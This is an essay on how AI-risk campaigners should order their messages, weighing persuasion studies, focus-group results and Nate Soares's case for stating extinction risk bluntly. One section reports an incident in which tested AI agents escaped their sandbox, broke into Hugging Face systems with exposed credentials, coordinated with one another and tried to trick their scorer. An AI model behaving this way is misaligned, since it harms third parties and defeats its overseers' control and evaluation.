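People who had signed a petition about litter and scenery were almost three times as likely to accept a sign about driving as people who had signed nothing. This is encouraging for campaigners who hope that people who help with one AI problem will then help with another.

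Nobody has obtained effects this large again. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, which pooled the early studies, put the average correlation between using the technique and getting agreement at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of the people in a study say yes, that correlation means the rate of agreement is about 17 percentage points higher among those who got the small request first. The technique worked only for good causes. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

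Starting with a small request can also backfire. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the large request and when. People who had agreed to a small request were more likely to accept the large one than a control group that had received no small request, if a different person asked or if two days had passed. When the same person asked immediately, they were less likely to accept than the control group. A campaigner who has just got a voter's signature on a chatbot petition would therefore do better to come back another day to ask her to give up her Saturday, or to have a colleague ask.

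### Large favours before small ones

In the opposite approach, the *door-in-the-face technique*, someone first asks for a favour so large that almost everyone refuses, and then asks for the smaller one they wanted all along. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. When this was the only request, 16.7% agreed. Among students who had first refused to volunteer at a detention centre every week for two years, 50% agreed. In a third group, the researchers described the two-year commitment but didn't ask for it before asking about the zoo, and 25% agreed. Refusing the large request therefore seemed to matter more than hearing about it, though each group had only 24 students.

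This technique has replicated better. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century* (2021), Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment in Cologne. They approached 410 people on campus and found almost the same pattern 45 years later, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, their own account for the professional society SPSP.

The average effect is still modest, and smaller for what people do than for what they agree to do. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found that the technique had a correlation of 0.126 with agreeing to a request and 0.052 with carrying it out, and the second figure wasn't statistically significant. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) covered more studies and found correlations of 0.14 and 0.08.

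Both techniques can work because they depend on different conditions. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that door-in-the-face worked only when little time passed between the requests, but the delay made no overall difference to foot-in-the-door. Door-in-the-face also requires the same person to make both requests. In another of Cialdini's experiments, 55.5% agreed to the smaller favour when the person they had just refused asked for it, but only 10.5% did when somebody else asked. Door-in-the-face therefore has to happen within one conversation, so only foot-in-the-door could help a campaign that starts with small favours and takes a year to reach large ones.

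### When the second step is a belief

These experiments measured whether people did a favour, whereas "AI could kill everyone" is an alarming claim that a voter could accept without doing anything. A campaigner could open with extinction and ask only for a signature, or open with jobs and ask for a year of volunteering. Foot-in-the-door is therefore not direct evidence for opening with jobs, nor is door-in-the-face for opening with extinction. Whether either effect applies to claims depends on why it works.

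The usual explanation for foot-in-the-door is *self-perception*, the idea that people learn what they are like by noticing what they do. A person who has put a small sign in her window concludes that she is someone who helps good causes. A voter who signs a petition about chatbots may likewise come to see herself as someone who does something about AI, and then agree to attend a talk on superintelligence. But her new self-image would give her no reason to think the speaker was right, because her own behaviour is not evidence of what a machine might do.

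Self-perception may not even explain the results for favours. Dolinski (2009) describes his findings as a serious challenge to it. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that several processes operate at once, including a wish to be consistent and irritation at feeling pushed. The wish to be consistent could help change beliefs too, but only if the voter sees the second claim as following from the first. If she has agreed that companies can't fully control their chatbots, it would be a little inconsistent for her to insist that they will control something much more powerful. But she can consistently agree that AI threatens jobs and dismiss the risk of extinction.

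Some psychologists expect actions to change beliefs more directly. In a classic type of experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel they chose to write it should then move towards the view they argued for, to reduce the discomfort of contradicting themselves. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* reports a large international attempt to repeat the effect. Feeling free to refuse made no reliable difference to people's attitudes, though those who wrote the essay did move towards its position, compared with those who wrote about something neutral. Arguing for a view may thus make people a little more favourable to it, but signing a petition about jobs doesn't involve arguing that AI could cause extinction.

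Cialdini explained door-in-the-face by *reciprocal concessions*: the person asking settles for less, so the other person feels obliged to give something too. This explanation doesn't apply well to claims. If a voter rejects the extinction warning and the campaigner replies, "All right, but will you at least accept that AI will take jobs?", he has conceded nothing to her and has given her reason to suspect that he never believed the first claim.

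He can make a real concession on policy. He might ask her to support a ban on superintelligence and, if she refuses, ask her to support independent safety tests. He would still have to say that extinction is possible, because he is compromising on what Congress should do and the danger hasn't changed.

### Anchors and contrasts

In *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) suspected that door-in-the-face works because the second request looks small beside the first. This explanation would apply more easily to claims than reciprocal concession would. To separate the two explanations, they had callers ask 77 students to volunteer for a mental health programme.

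The caller asked one group for two hours a week for two years and, after they refused, for two hours on a single occasion. He asked two other groups to do a two-hour job and, after they refused, a different job that took just as long. He told one of these groups that the second job would be easier for them. He told the other that it was less useful to him, which made the second request a concession.

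| What the second request offered | Agreed by phone | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| A much smaller commitment | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| An easier job, with no concession by the caller | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| A concession by the caller, but no easier job | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Nothing, as this was the only request | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The concession alone made no significant difference, while the promise of an easier job worked about as well as the full technique. But each group had only about 20 students, so one student could change a group's result by about five percentage points. The Cologne team concluded that its results supported reciprocity, and the question remains open. Miller and colleagues also admit that a simple contrast can't fully explain the effect, because the technique failed when people heard both requests together and could choose, or when a different person made the second request.

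If contrast affects people's judgments, mentioning extinction early could change how they see whatever comes next. A rule on safety testing might seem mild after talk of a worldwide ban. Job losses might also seem trivial after talk of everyone dying, as the "AI ethics" camp fears they will.

Research on other kinds of judgement has found that what people hear first can pull their later judgements towards it or push them away. The pull is called *anchoring*. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. The push is called a *contrast effect*. In surveys by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 61% of Americans said that a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to have an abortion.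 Only 48% said so if the interviewer had first asked about abortion when the baby had a serious defect, perhaps because not wanting more children seemed a weaker reason by comparison.

Miller and colleagues use social judgment theory to predict which effect will occur. A person's judgement moves towards an anchor near the edge of what she considers reasonable and away from one far outside it. A voter who finds extinction absurd should then find the warning about jobs more moderate than she otherwise would. That would help a campaigner whose main concern is jobs, but not one who wants to convince her that extinction is a real risk. A voter who finds extinction plausible might become more worried about AI in general, or she might treat jobs like the weaker reason in the abortion survey and stop caring about them.

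Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little support to the idea that warnings of catastrophe make present harms seem minor by contrast, since headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's concern about those harms. But people can say they are concerned about both problems without giving anything up, so the result doesn't rule out a contrast effect when they have to choose which one to act on.

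For policy, the gain from contrast probably depends on how popular the smaller measure already is. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found that the technique raised agreement more when fewer people would have agreed anyway. Most Americans already support independent safety standards, which leaves little room to increase support. A campaigner would have more to gain by using the technique to ask for something few people do, such as phoning a representative. The same campaigner would also have to make both requests. If one group demands a ban and another then proposes safety tests, any benefit has to come from something else, such as radical flank effects, which researchers study separately.

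### No test of order with AI claims

No experiment published since 2023 appears to have given people the same claims about AI risk in randomly assigned orders. The 2026 focus groups reacted to only one order.

An experiment to test the effect of order wouldn't be difficult. If order mattered as much as door-in-the-face does on average, about 200 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. If instead 30% of people accepted the extinction claim in one order and 35% in the other, a study would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many surveys about AI are that large, but their respondents usually answer the questions in a sequence chosen for other reasons.

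## Whether concern about everyday harms carries over to extinction

A campaigner who opens with everyday harms to warn people about extinction relies on *carry-over*, in which people who accept one claim about AI come to accept a more alarming one. For example, a voter who agrees that AI is taking entry-level jobs would also have to come to believe that AI could kill everyone. If carry-over doesn't happen, opening with everyday harms achieves no more than never mentioning extinction. Foot-in-the-door experiments offer little guidance because they measured whether people agreed to favours rather than whether they changed their beliefs. The evidence about AI comes mainly from one set of focus groups and the experience of a few campaigners.

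### The gateway argument

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that worries about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance "may be the gateway that gets x-risk [existential risk] on the table". The article connects these worries to fears of catastrophe. One such fear is *gradual disempowerment*, in which machines take over one role after another until people have no say left, and a worker who has lost her job to AI has already experienced a small part of this.

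In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the race to build more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Yet an NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Transformer suggests that AI safety advocates could draw on this anger if they gave up some control over the message.

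Alex McCoy, who runs the left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told the publication that everyday worries are what people feel right now. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he added, referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites an NBC report that Humans First was incubated and given an initial loan by the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023.

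McCoy is probably right that many people hold both worries, since similar shares reported each one in October's AP-NORC poll. But this only suggests that voters who worry about jobs won't reject a warning about extinction outright, not that their worry makes them readier to believe it. Voters lean towards the economy when pollsters make them choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control concerns them more, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

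Part of the gateway argument does not depend on voters' concern about everyday harms carrying over to extinction. If angry constituents push a senator to hold hearings on AI and jobs, an adviser who fears extinction can raise that risk with the senator, whatever the constituents think. A campaigner trying to persuade voters on their doorsteps does need their concern to carry over.

### A script that failed halfway

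The firm Engagious began its focus groups in the summer of 2026 expecting that a script would have to start with people's present concerns about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. This prediction closely matches everyday-harms-first. On 28 and 29 July, Engagious ran dial tests of the script with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to rate it moment by moment.

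The script was less persuasive about catastrophe. As a reason to worry, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Engagious reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. Participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

This result counts against the simplest version of the gateway argument. The conservatives had heard about harms that people recognise, but any credibility this gave the script didn't stop them from seeing the catastrophe as conjecture. Engagious admits that it hadn't foreseen the need for a real example of harm.

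### The break-in at Hugging Face

Such an example had just become available, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in a *sandbox* (an environment isolated from the internet). It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

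According to OpenAI's technical report, from 8 July agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into parts of those systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

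Investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received an impossible task by mistake. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

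### The second round

Engagious held its second round on 13 and 20 August, before METR published these figures. The new script replaced the three executives' warnings with a simpler account, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, hacked others and engaged in deception.

| | Round one, July | Round two, August |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason to take catastrophe seriously** | Warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei | The break-in at Hugging Face |
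| **A claim about present harm** | AI is making people dumber | AI is dehumanising |
| **Science fiction** | No open acknowledgement | The script admitted that the risk sounds like Hollywood |
| **Response to the catastrophe claim** | Fairly convincing to liberals, not to conservatives | Plausible to both |

Engagious describes the incident's persuasive effect as sizeable. Most participants hadn't heard of it before, and many were horrified. As they came to believe in the danger, they also began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. PauseAI and Trippenbach's team, by contrast, both blame films for making the danger seem unreal. Perhaps a familiar story makes the danger more believable once people know that something similar has happened.

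The full script in August began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face incident, future catastrophe and finally regulation. Engagious recommends this sequence for men and women on both sides of politics. But every group heard the topics in that order. None heard about the Hugging Face incident without first hearing about the everyday harms, so the groups can't show whether those harms contributed anything. A campaigner could read the same results as a reason to open with the incident.

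The comparison between rounds is also confounded. The claim about dumber people had done poorly because AI users didn't think it applied to them, and its replacement scored much better. A more agreeable opening may have made people more receptive. The new line about Hollywood may also have helped by showing that the speaker knew how he sounded. More details of the incident also came out between rounds, though this matters less if most participants hadn't followed the news.

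Focus groups are small, and Engagious's two-page summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. People in focus groups also often agree out of politeness, but that probably doesn't explain much here, because participants in the same research heard an optimistic script about AI and refused to believe its promises about longer lives, food production and the economy.

The danger participants came to accept was also broader than extinction. The last part of the script covered people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans on its own. A participant could find all of that plausible and still think it absurd that everyone might die. The tests also don't measure how many people would have stayed for the second half at home, because focus group participants generally stay for the whole session.

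### The recruits who never arrived

A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI thinking about this question used to expect that people who supported a pause in AI development for any reason would eventually become concerned about extinction. They compared this with people who become vegan for environmental reasons and, in the campaigner's view, usually come to share the moral objection to eating animals. Starting with other concerns seemed a more efficient way to recruit because more people would listen at first.

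The campaigner changed their mind because recruiting people this way was harder than they had expected. They persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. A few media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner wasn't sure why PauseAI had gained no momentum from these efforts, but thought any momentum would have taken it in the wrong direction anyway.

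The campaigner now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does, including protests about something more specific. When the group protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, its signs, speeches and comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care. The campaigner sees such protests as a compromise with current news, worth making only if they lead back to extinction.

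This experience counts against everyday-harms-first because hardly any artists responded to the appeal about copyright. The campaigner therefore never had a group of artists whose views on extinction could change. The artists may have ignored PauseAI because they already knew it as a group that talks about the end of the world, or because few members of a large Facebook group see any given post. Copyright is also a narrower grievance than jobs or children. Still, the episode shows that a familiar harm doesn't guarantee an audience, although people who favour opening with one tend to assume it does.

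The comparison with vegans may fail for another reason. People who eat meat have a motive to resist the moral argument against it, because accepting it would mean giving up meat. Those who have already given it up for the climate no longer have that motive. But people who doubt that AI could kill everyone usually do so because the idea sounds far-fetched, and joining a campaign about copyright doesn't make it sound more plausible.

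Some people do move from everyday worries to extinction. In *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, Mike says he used to share the more common concerns, such as cyber theft and children relying on chatbots. He changed his mind within six months, starting with *AI 2027*, an article that sets out a possible timeline for AI's development. He came round after reading a direct case for the larger danger, not through learning more about chatbots. One man's account can't show how common this is, but it suggests that even a warning that opens with everyday harms has to make the extinction argument at some point.

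Others never come to worry about extinction, but some campaigns can still include them. One sceptic told PauseAI's American branch that he doubted AI would cause extinction but worried about misinformation, plagiarism and lost jobs, and asked how it would appeal to people like him. The group replied that it is a coalition of people who want a pause. If all its members make the same demand, it can use his support without persuading him about extinction.

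### How much carry-over would be enough?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to measure. Suppose a campaigner wants as many people as possible to believe that AI could cause extinction. *Retention* is the share of the audience that stays through the opening, and *acceptance* is the share of those who consider the extinction claim and end up believing it. A campaigner who opens with jobs also needs people to follow him from jobs to extinction, instead of treating it as a change of subject. In this calculation, carry-over means only that step. Opening with jobs wins if

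retention × carry-over × acceptance (jobs opening) > retention × acceptance (extinction opening)

The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumption that opening with jobs keeps more of the audience and earns some trust, so that more of those who consider the extinction claim believe it.

| | Opens with jobs | Opens with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
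| Retention | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Acceptance | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| People who end up believing | 245 × carry-over | 100 |

The two openings do equally well when carry-over is 100 ÷ 245, or about 41%. If more than 41% of the people who stay to hear about jobs become concerned about extinction too, the speaker should open with jobs. If fewer do, he should open with extinction, even though it drives away most of his audience.

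Now change only the share of people who stay after hearing about extinction.

| Retention with the extinction opening | Carry-over the jobs opening needs |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | More than 1, so it can't win |

Much of the dispute is about retention. Trippenbach's team thinks that most people can't engage with extinction, which would put retention near the top of the table. Jeffrey Ladish, who finds that strangers in bars ask to hear more, would put it near the bottom. They could agree on how many people move from worrying about jobs to worrying about extinction and still recommend different openings. With a carry-over of 0.3, for example, the jobs opening wins in the first row and loses in all the others.

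If talking about jobs doesn't make the audience trust the speaker more, so that acceptance is 0.25 for both openings, the jobs opening needs a carry-over of 0.57 instead of 0.41. A retention of 0.7 would also be optimistic for a year-long campaign, since people unsubscribe from newsletters and stop coming to meetings.

Nobody has published a measurement of retention for either opening, and there is only slightly more evidence on acceptance. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe raise concern about it, but being concerned about it is not the same as believing in it. Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people’s minds on the AI threat*, asked users of a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous to rate its messages on a scale from "Not at all" helpful to "Completely changed my mind". He received 24 ratings, all from people who had chosen to use the chatbot and rate it.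 One of those who gave it a zero had already been convinced, so a low score didn't always mean disagreement.

A proper measurement would also have to exclude people who were already convinced, because counting them as converts would overstate the effect of either opening. Engagious came closest to observing carry-over, but it did not count how many people showed it. Its July groups suggest that carry-over from everyday harms alone may be low among conservatives, and its August groups suggest that adding an example between everyday harms and extinction can raise it.

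### Claims that connect jobs to extinction

Speakers try to extend people's concern about everyday harms to extinction by using *bridge claims*, which listeners can accept from what they already know and which make the risk of extinction easier to believe. The most common is that AI companies don't understand or control what they are building. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that people who disagree about the exact odds of extinction should start with what they agree on, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence "with very little idea of what they're doing". He thinks this is usually the most important point to convey.

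The claim that companies could lose control of a powerful AI connects better with some everyday harms than with others. When a chatbot encourages a child to hurt herself, it is doing something its makers presumably tried to prevent, so a parent who hears about it has a reason to doubt that the same company could control a far more powerful system. A graduate who can't find work because AI has taken entry-level jobs learns that AI is capable, but not that anyone has lost control of it, since the AI is generally doing what its makers and the employers wanted. Harm to children may therefore be a better opening than job losses for a speaker who plans to go on to extinction, although jobs scored slightly higher when people ranked slogans.

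A speaker who opens with jobs can use the idea of replacement to lead into larger risks without changing the subject. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. By the end of that sequence, people have lost their say over the future, which is the permanent disempowerment that many extinction-first campaigners also warn about. But the listener may conclude that the worst outcome is a world run by machines and their owners, rather than human extinction.

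Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, similarly moves from harmed children to lost jobs and then to power concentrated in "a handful of billionaires and their machines" in the institute's announcement of the declaration. He mostly blames people for these harms and mentions machines only at the end.

Other campaigners connect the harms by arguing that companies shouldn't make decisions with such large consequences by themselves. *Announcing Humans in Control* introduces a grassroots group that takes this approach, talking about employment, data centres, child safety, scams and surveillance alongside the possibility that people lose control of future systems. Voters can agree with the principle whatever they think about extinction, so it is a good basis for a coalition. But it is a weak way to change their estimate of the danger, because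 it would be just as sound if AI could never kill anyone.

### Why an incident may persuade when a soft claim doesn't

A voter still has to take the speaker's word for a bridge claim, but she can check an incident. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies can't keep control of their systems. The table uses Bayes' rule, again with invented numbers, to show how much each piece of news should change that estimate.

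| What she hears | How likely if they can't keep control | How likely if they can | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is taking entry-level jobs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| AI executives warn of disaster, and she half trusts them | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| AI executives warn of disaster, and she thinks they would say so anyway | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% |

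The news about jobs, like the claims that even a crank gets right, doesn't change her view. The executives' warnings change it only if she thinks they wouldn't warn of a danger that wasn't real, which may explain why the July script worked better on liberals than on conservatives. The break-in changes her view more, and its effect doesn't depend on her opinion of the person at her door.

The company's admission of what happened also helps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* acknowledges that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The technical report includes details that directly support the bridge claim. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test. On-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

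Even so, an incident supports only part of the argument for extinction risk. If the voter thinks loss of control would lead to extinction one time in ten, and extinction couldn't happen without it, her estimate of extinction rises from 2% to about 6%. The speaker still has to explain why much more powerful systems might kill people, even though these agents killed nobody.

Campaigners noticed the value of alarming incidents well before 2026. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes how Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved so aggressively that some sceptics began to take the dangers of AI more seriously. They included Gary Marcus, a critic of the technology who was troubled by how hastily companies had released it, and the podcast host Russ Roberts. But Roberts had also interviewed Erik Hoel, who talked openly about extinction rather than retreating to lesser risks, so the chatbot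 may not be what changed his mind. The essay also warns that campaigners can waste a scare by responding to it badly. It points out that much of the public grew more sceptical about climate change as the evidence became stronger, and warns that opinion on AI could split along party lines in the same way.

News coverage alone may not make enough people aware of an incident to change public opinion. Most of the August participants learned about the Hugging Face incident from the script, weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. National opinion moved little in the following month. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% said that AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% in August. The difference could easily be chance, and any real change could be due to Coxon's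 resignation, which came between the two polls. The hacks may have persuaded people who heard them explained but had little effect on the country as a whole.

Campaigners need to describe the incident accurately, because a dramatic version is easy to discredit. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. These accounts are compatible, and together they introduce the extinction argument better than a story about malicious machines would, because the argument requires only a very capable AI that pursues a goal and doesn't stop when people are in the way.

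## The case for saying the worst first, and its record

Some campaigners see no need to lead up to extinction. The PauseAI campaigner who had tried copyright first came to this view through disappointment, while Nate Soares of MIRI came to it by considering how listeners judge a speaker. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people who fear extinction should say so "loudly and often", even if they work in policy, where most people advise tact. He thinks that talking about something milder makes speakers look embarrassed and their proposals look suspicious, and draws attention to the wrong problem.

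### Embarrassment, suspicion and misdirected attention

Soares believes people are very good at reading social cues, so if a speaker seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone, the listener will treat the idea as shameful. His main example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries and feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

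The guests had clearly misjudged their audience. But the official already feared extinction, so the dinner doesn't show that a confident speaker can make others fear it. Embarrassment also can't explain the British trial's result, because people there read about extinction with no speaker present and were less willing to act than people who read about other harms.

The suspicion arises when a listener compares the danger with the request. Soares asks why someone who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose that companies file annual reports. He thinks people notice the mismatch and find it "fishy". They can notice it only if they know what the speaker believes. A voter who hears about chatbots and is then asked to support a chatbot law sees nothing odd. She would if the campaigner had just warned her about extinction, or if she looked him up afterwards and learned that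 he feared it.

Soares's worry about attention comes from watching advocates in Washington. Some who worry more about superintelligence talk to members of Congress only about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons. He thinks that at best they waste the meeting, and at worst they discourage a legislator who had begun to worry about superintelligence, then exasperate her when they return a year later to say that everyone is on track to die. They can also make enemies of politicians who would agree with them about superintelligence but dislike ordinary technology regulation.

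This argument is more convincing for legislators than for voters. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's worry about present harms, and headlines about present harms may not reduce worry about catastrophe either. But a legislator can hold only so many hearings, and an advocate may get only one meeting a year.

### What counts as courage

In the discussion below the essay, Soares gave examples of the sentences he has in mind. The table paraphrases them.

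| Courageous | Evasive, if the speaker thinks the danger is substantial |
|---|---|
| The race to superintelligence is absurdly risky, and humanity shouldn't be running it. | Everyone can agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. |
| The risk isn't tiny. I think it is the likeliest cause of your death. | Even if you think the chance is very small, the consequences are so huge that it deserves attention. |
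| No company should race to superintelligence, including mine, but I think I'd do it better than the next one. | In unlikely but extreme cases, these companies endanger civilisation, and they should manage that risk. |

Soares objects to the sentences in the right-hand column, even though every one could be true, because they give a false idea of what the speaker thinks. If a car were hurtling towards a cliff, he says, a passenger who suggested talking about "gravity risks" instead of saying "STOP" would be a bit cowardly. His test is whether the speaker has named the main problem and said how bad he thinks it is, not whether he has frightened the listener as much as he can. Someone who sincerely fears biological weapons more than superintelligence passes the test by talking about biological weapons.

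Soares adds that courage is about what people say, not their tone. He accepts that arrogance annoys people and can cause a backlash. A speaker can tell a senator that she doesn't have to agree, offer to explain his reasons whenever she likes, and work with her in the meantime on whatever they both want.

This proviso brings him closer to his opponents than the title of his book suggests. A campaigner who talks only about jobs for a year fails the test, but one who spends ninety seconds on jobs and then says plainly that AI could kill everyone has named the main problem and passes, if the voter is still listening. His argument is therefore much stronger against campaigns that mention only everyday harms than against those that start with everyday harms and get to extinction in the same conversation.

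### The defeat of SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Some of his friends helped draft it, and he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The early drafts had only "the faintest of teeth", the legislature removed those before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

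One of the drafters took the bill's defeat as proof that Soares's advice was wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares thought the defeat showed that the message wasn't working. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both talked as if AI were a normal young industry, and neither seemed to realise that anyone was trying to prevent extinction.

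| | A weaker bill | The actual bill | A bill that names extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the drafter is right** | It might become law. | It fails. | It fails by more. |
| **If Soares is right** | Even if it passes, nobody discusses extinction. | It fails, and politicians mistake it for ordinary regulation. | It may fail too, but politicians start arguing about extinction. |

California tried only the bill in the middle column, and its failure fits both views. Soares himself says the evidence doesn't favor either one. The remarks by Cruz and Vance don't help much either, because opponents of a bill use whichever arguments suit them. The two men might have talked about China and established companies even if the first page had mentioned extinction. Neither had any say in Newsom's decision.

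A commenter asked Soares who would have switched from opposing a mild bill to supporting a stronger one, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the mild one. Soares replied that, as far as he remembers, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. He admits that this could be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and the drafter could both be right, because the drafter was trying to pass a law while Soares wanted to change the public debate.

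Vance has since changed his tone. He told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. By then politicians had heard much blunter warnings, as Soares wanted, but AI agents had also hacked a company. The endorsements for Soares's book had impressed the drafter, who still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. Bluntness that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

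### What Soares's readers objected to

The commenter who dislikes hearing contested beliefs treated as obvious suggested that a speaker adjust how he makes a claim depending on whether the listener already agrees with it, already rejects it, would agree as soon as she thought about it, has no opinion, or has heard it and feels unsure. If he acts as if she must agree, she has no comfortable way to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" and he never learns her objection.

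Another commenter worried that extinction warnings can sound like a *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so big that a naive calculation favors handing over the wallet. People often hear that they should worry about remote possibilities because the consequences would be enormous, and they have learned to ignore such claims. According to the commenter, many critics of AI safety campaigners already believe that this is the campaigners' whole argument, and they regard it as a trick.

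Soares agrees that the argument does damage, but he blames timid speakers for it. He says hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is small, so they shouldn't talk as if it were. Other commenters pointed out that some informed sceptics put the chance of disaster at around 1%. Even so, a campaigner who thinks the chance is 10% or more can avoid the problem by giving that estimate, because people already consider it reasonable to insure against much less likely events.

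One reader noticed that the courageous examples all use "I". The speaker says what he thinks and leaves the listener free to disagree, whereas a speaker who says "we can all agree" tries to decide for her. It is easy to use "I" with either opening.

A commenter who puts the risk closer to 25% than to 90% raised a harder objection. At 25%, they said, some ways of stopping AI could leave the world worse off, so they can't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without also saying what they would want instead. They compared such a demand to that of Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime and then got something they hadn't wanted. A candid warning from such a speaker is longer and less quotable than Soares's examples.

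### When listeners discover a hidden aim

Soares's claim that people can tell when a speaker is being evasive resembles the *persuasion knowledge model*, a theory from consumer research that Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In their model, people learn over time how salespeople, advertisers and politicians try to influence them, and they use this knowledge alongside what they know about the topic and the speaker. Once they recognise something as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. A customer who realises that a shop assistant is complimenting her to sell a jacket may consider it fair salesmanship, but she is now judging the assistant as well as the jacket.

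Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested this in experiments published in 2000, using scenes of a shop assistant flattering a customer. People thought the assistant less sincere when a motive for the flattery was easy to see, for example when the flattery came before the sale instead of after it. When the motive was less obvious, distracted people were less likely to suspect it.

A busy voter may therefore not wonder why a campaigner is asking about chatbots. If she later learns that his group exists to prevent extinction, she may reinterpret the whole conversation. The effect could be weaker than in a shop, because the campaigner wasn't trying to make money from her, but stronger if she had volunteered for the group every Saturday for a year. Suppose a chatbot campaign attracts 300 members and one that is open about extinction attracts 200. The chatbot campaign loses its advantage if a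 third of its members leave when they learn its purpose, and it does worse still if they tell their friends.

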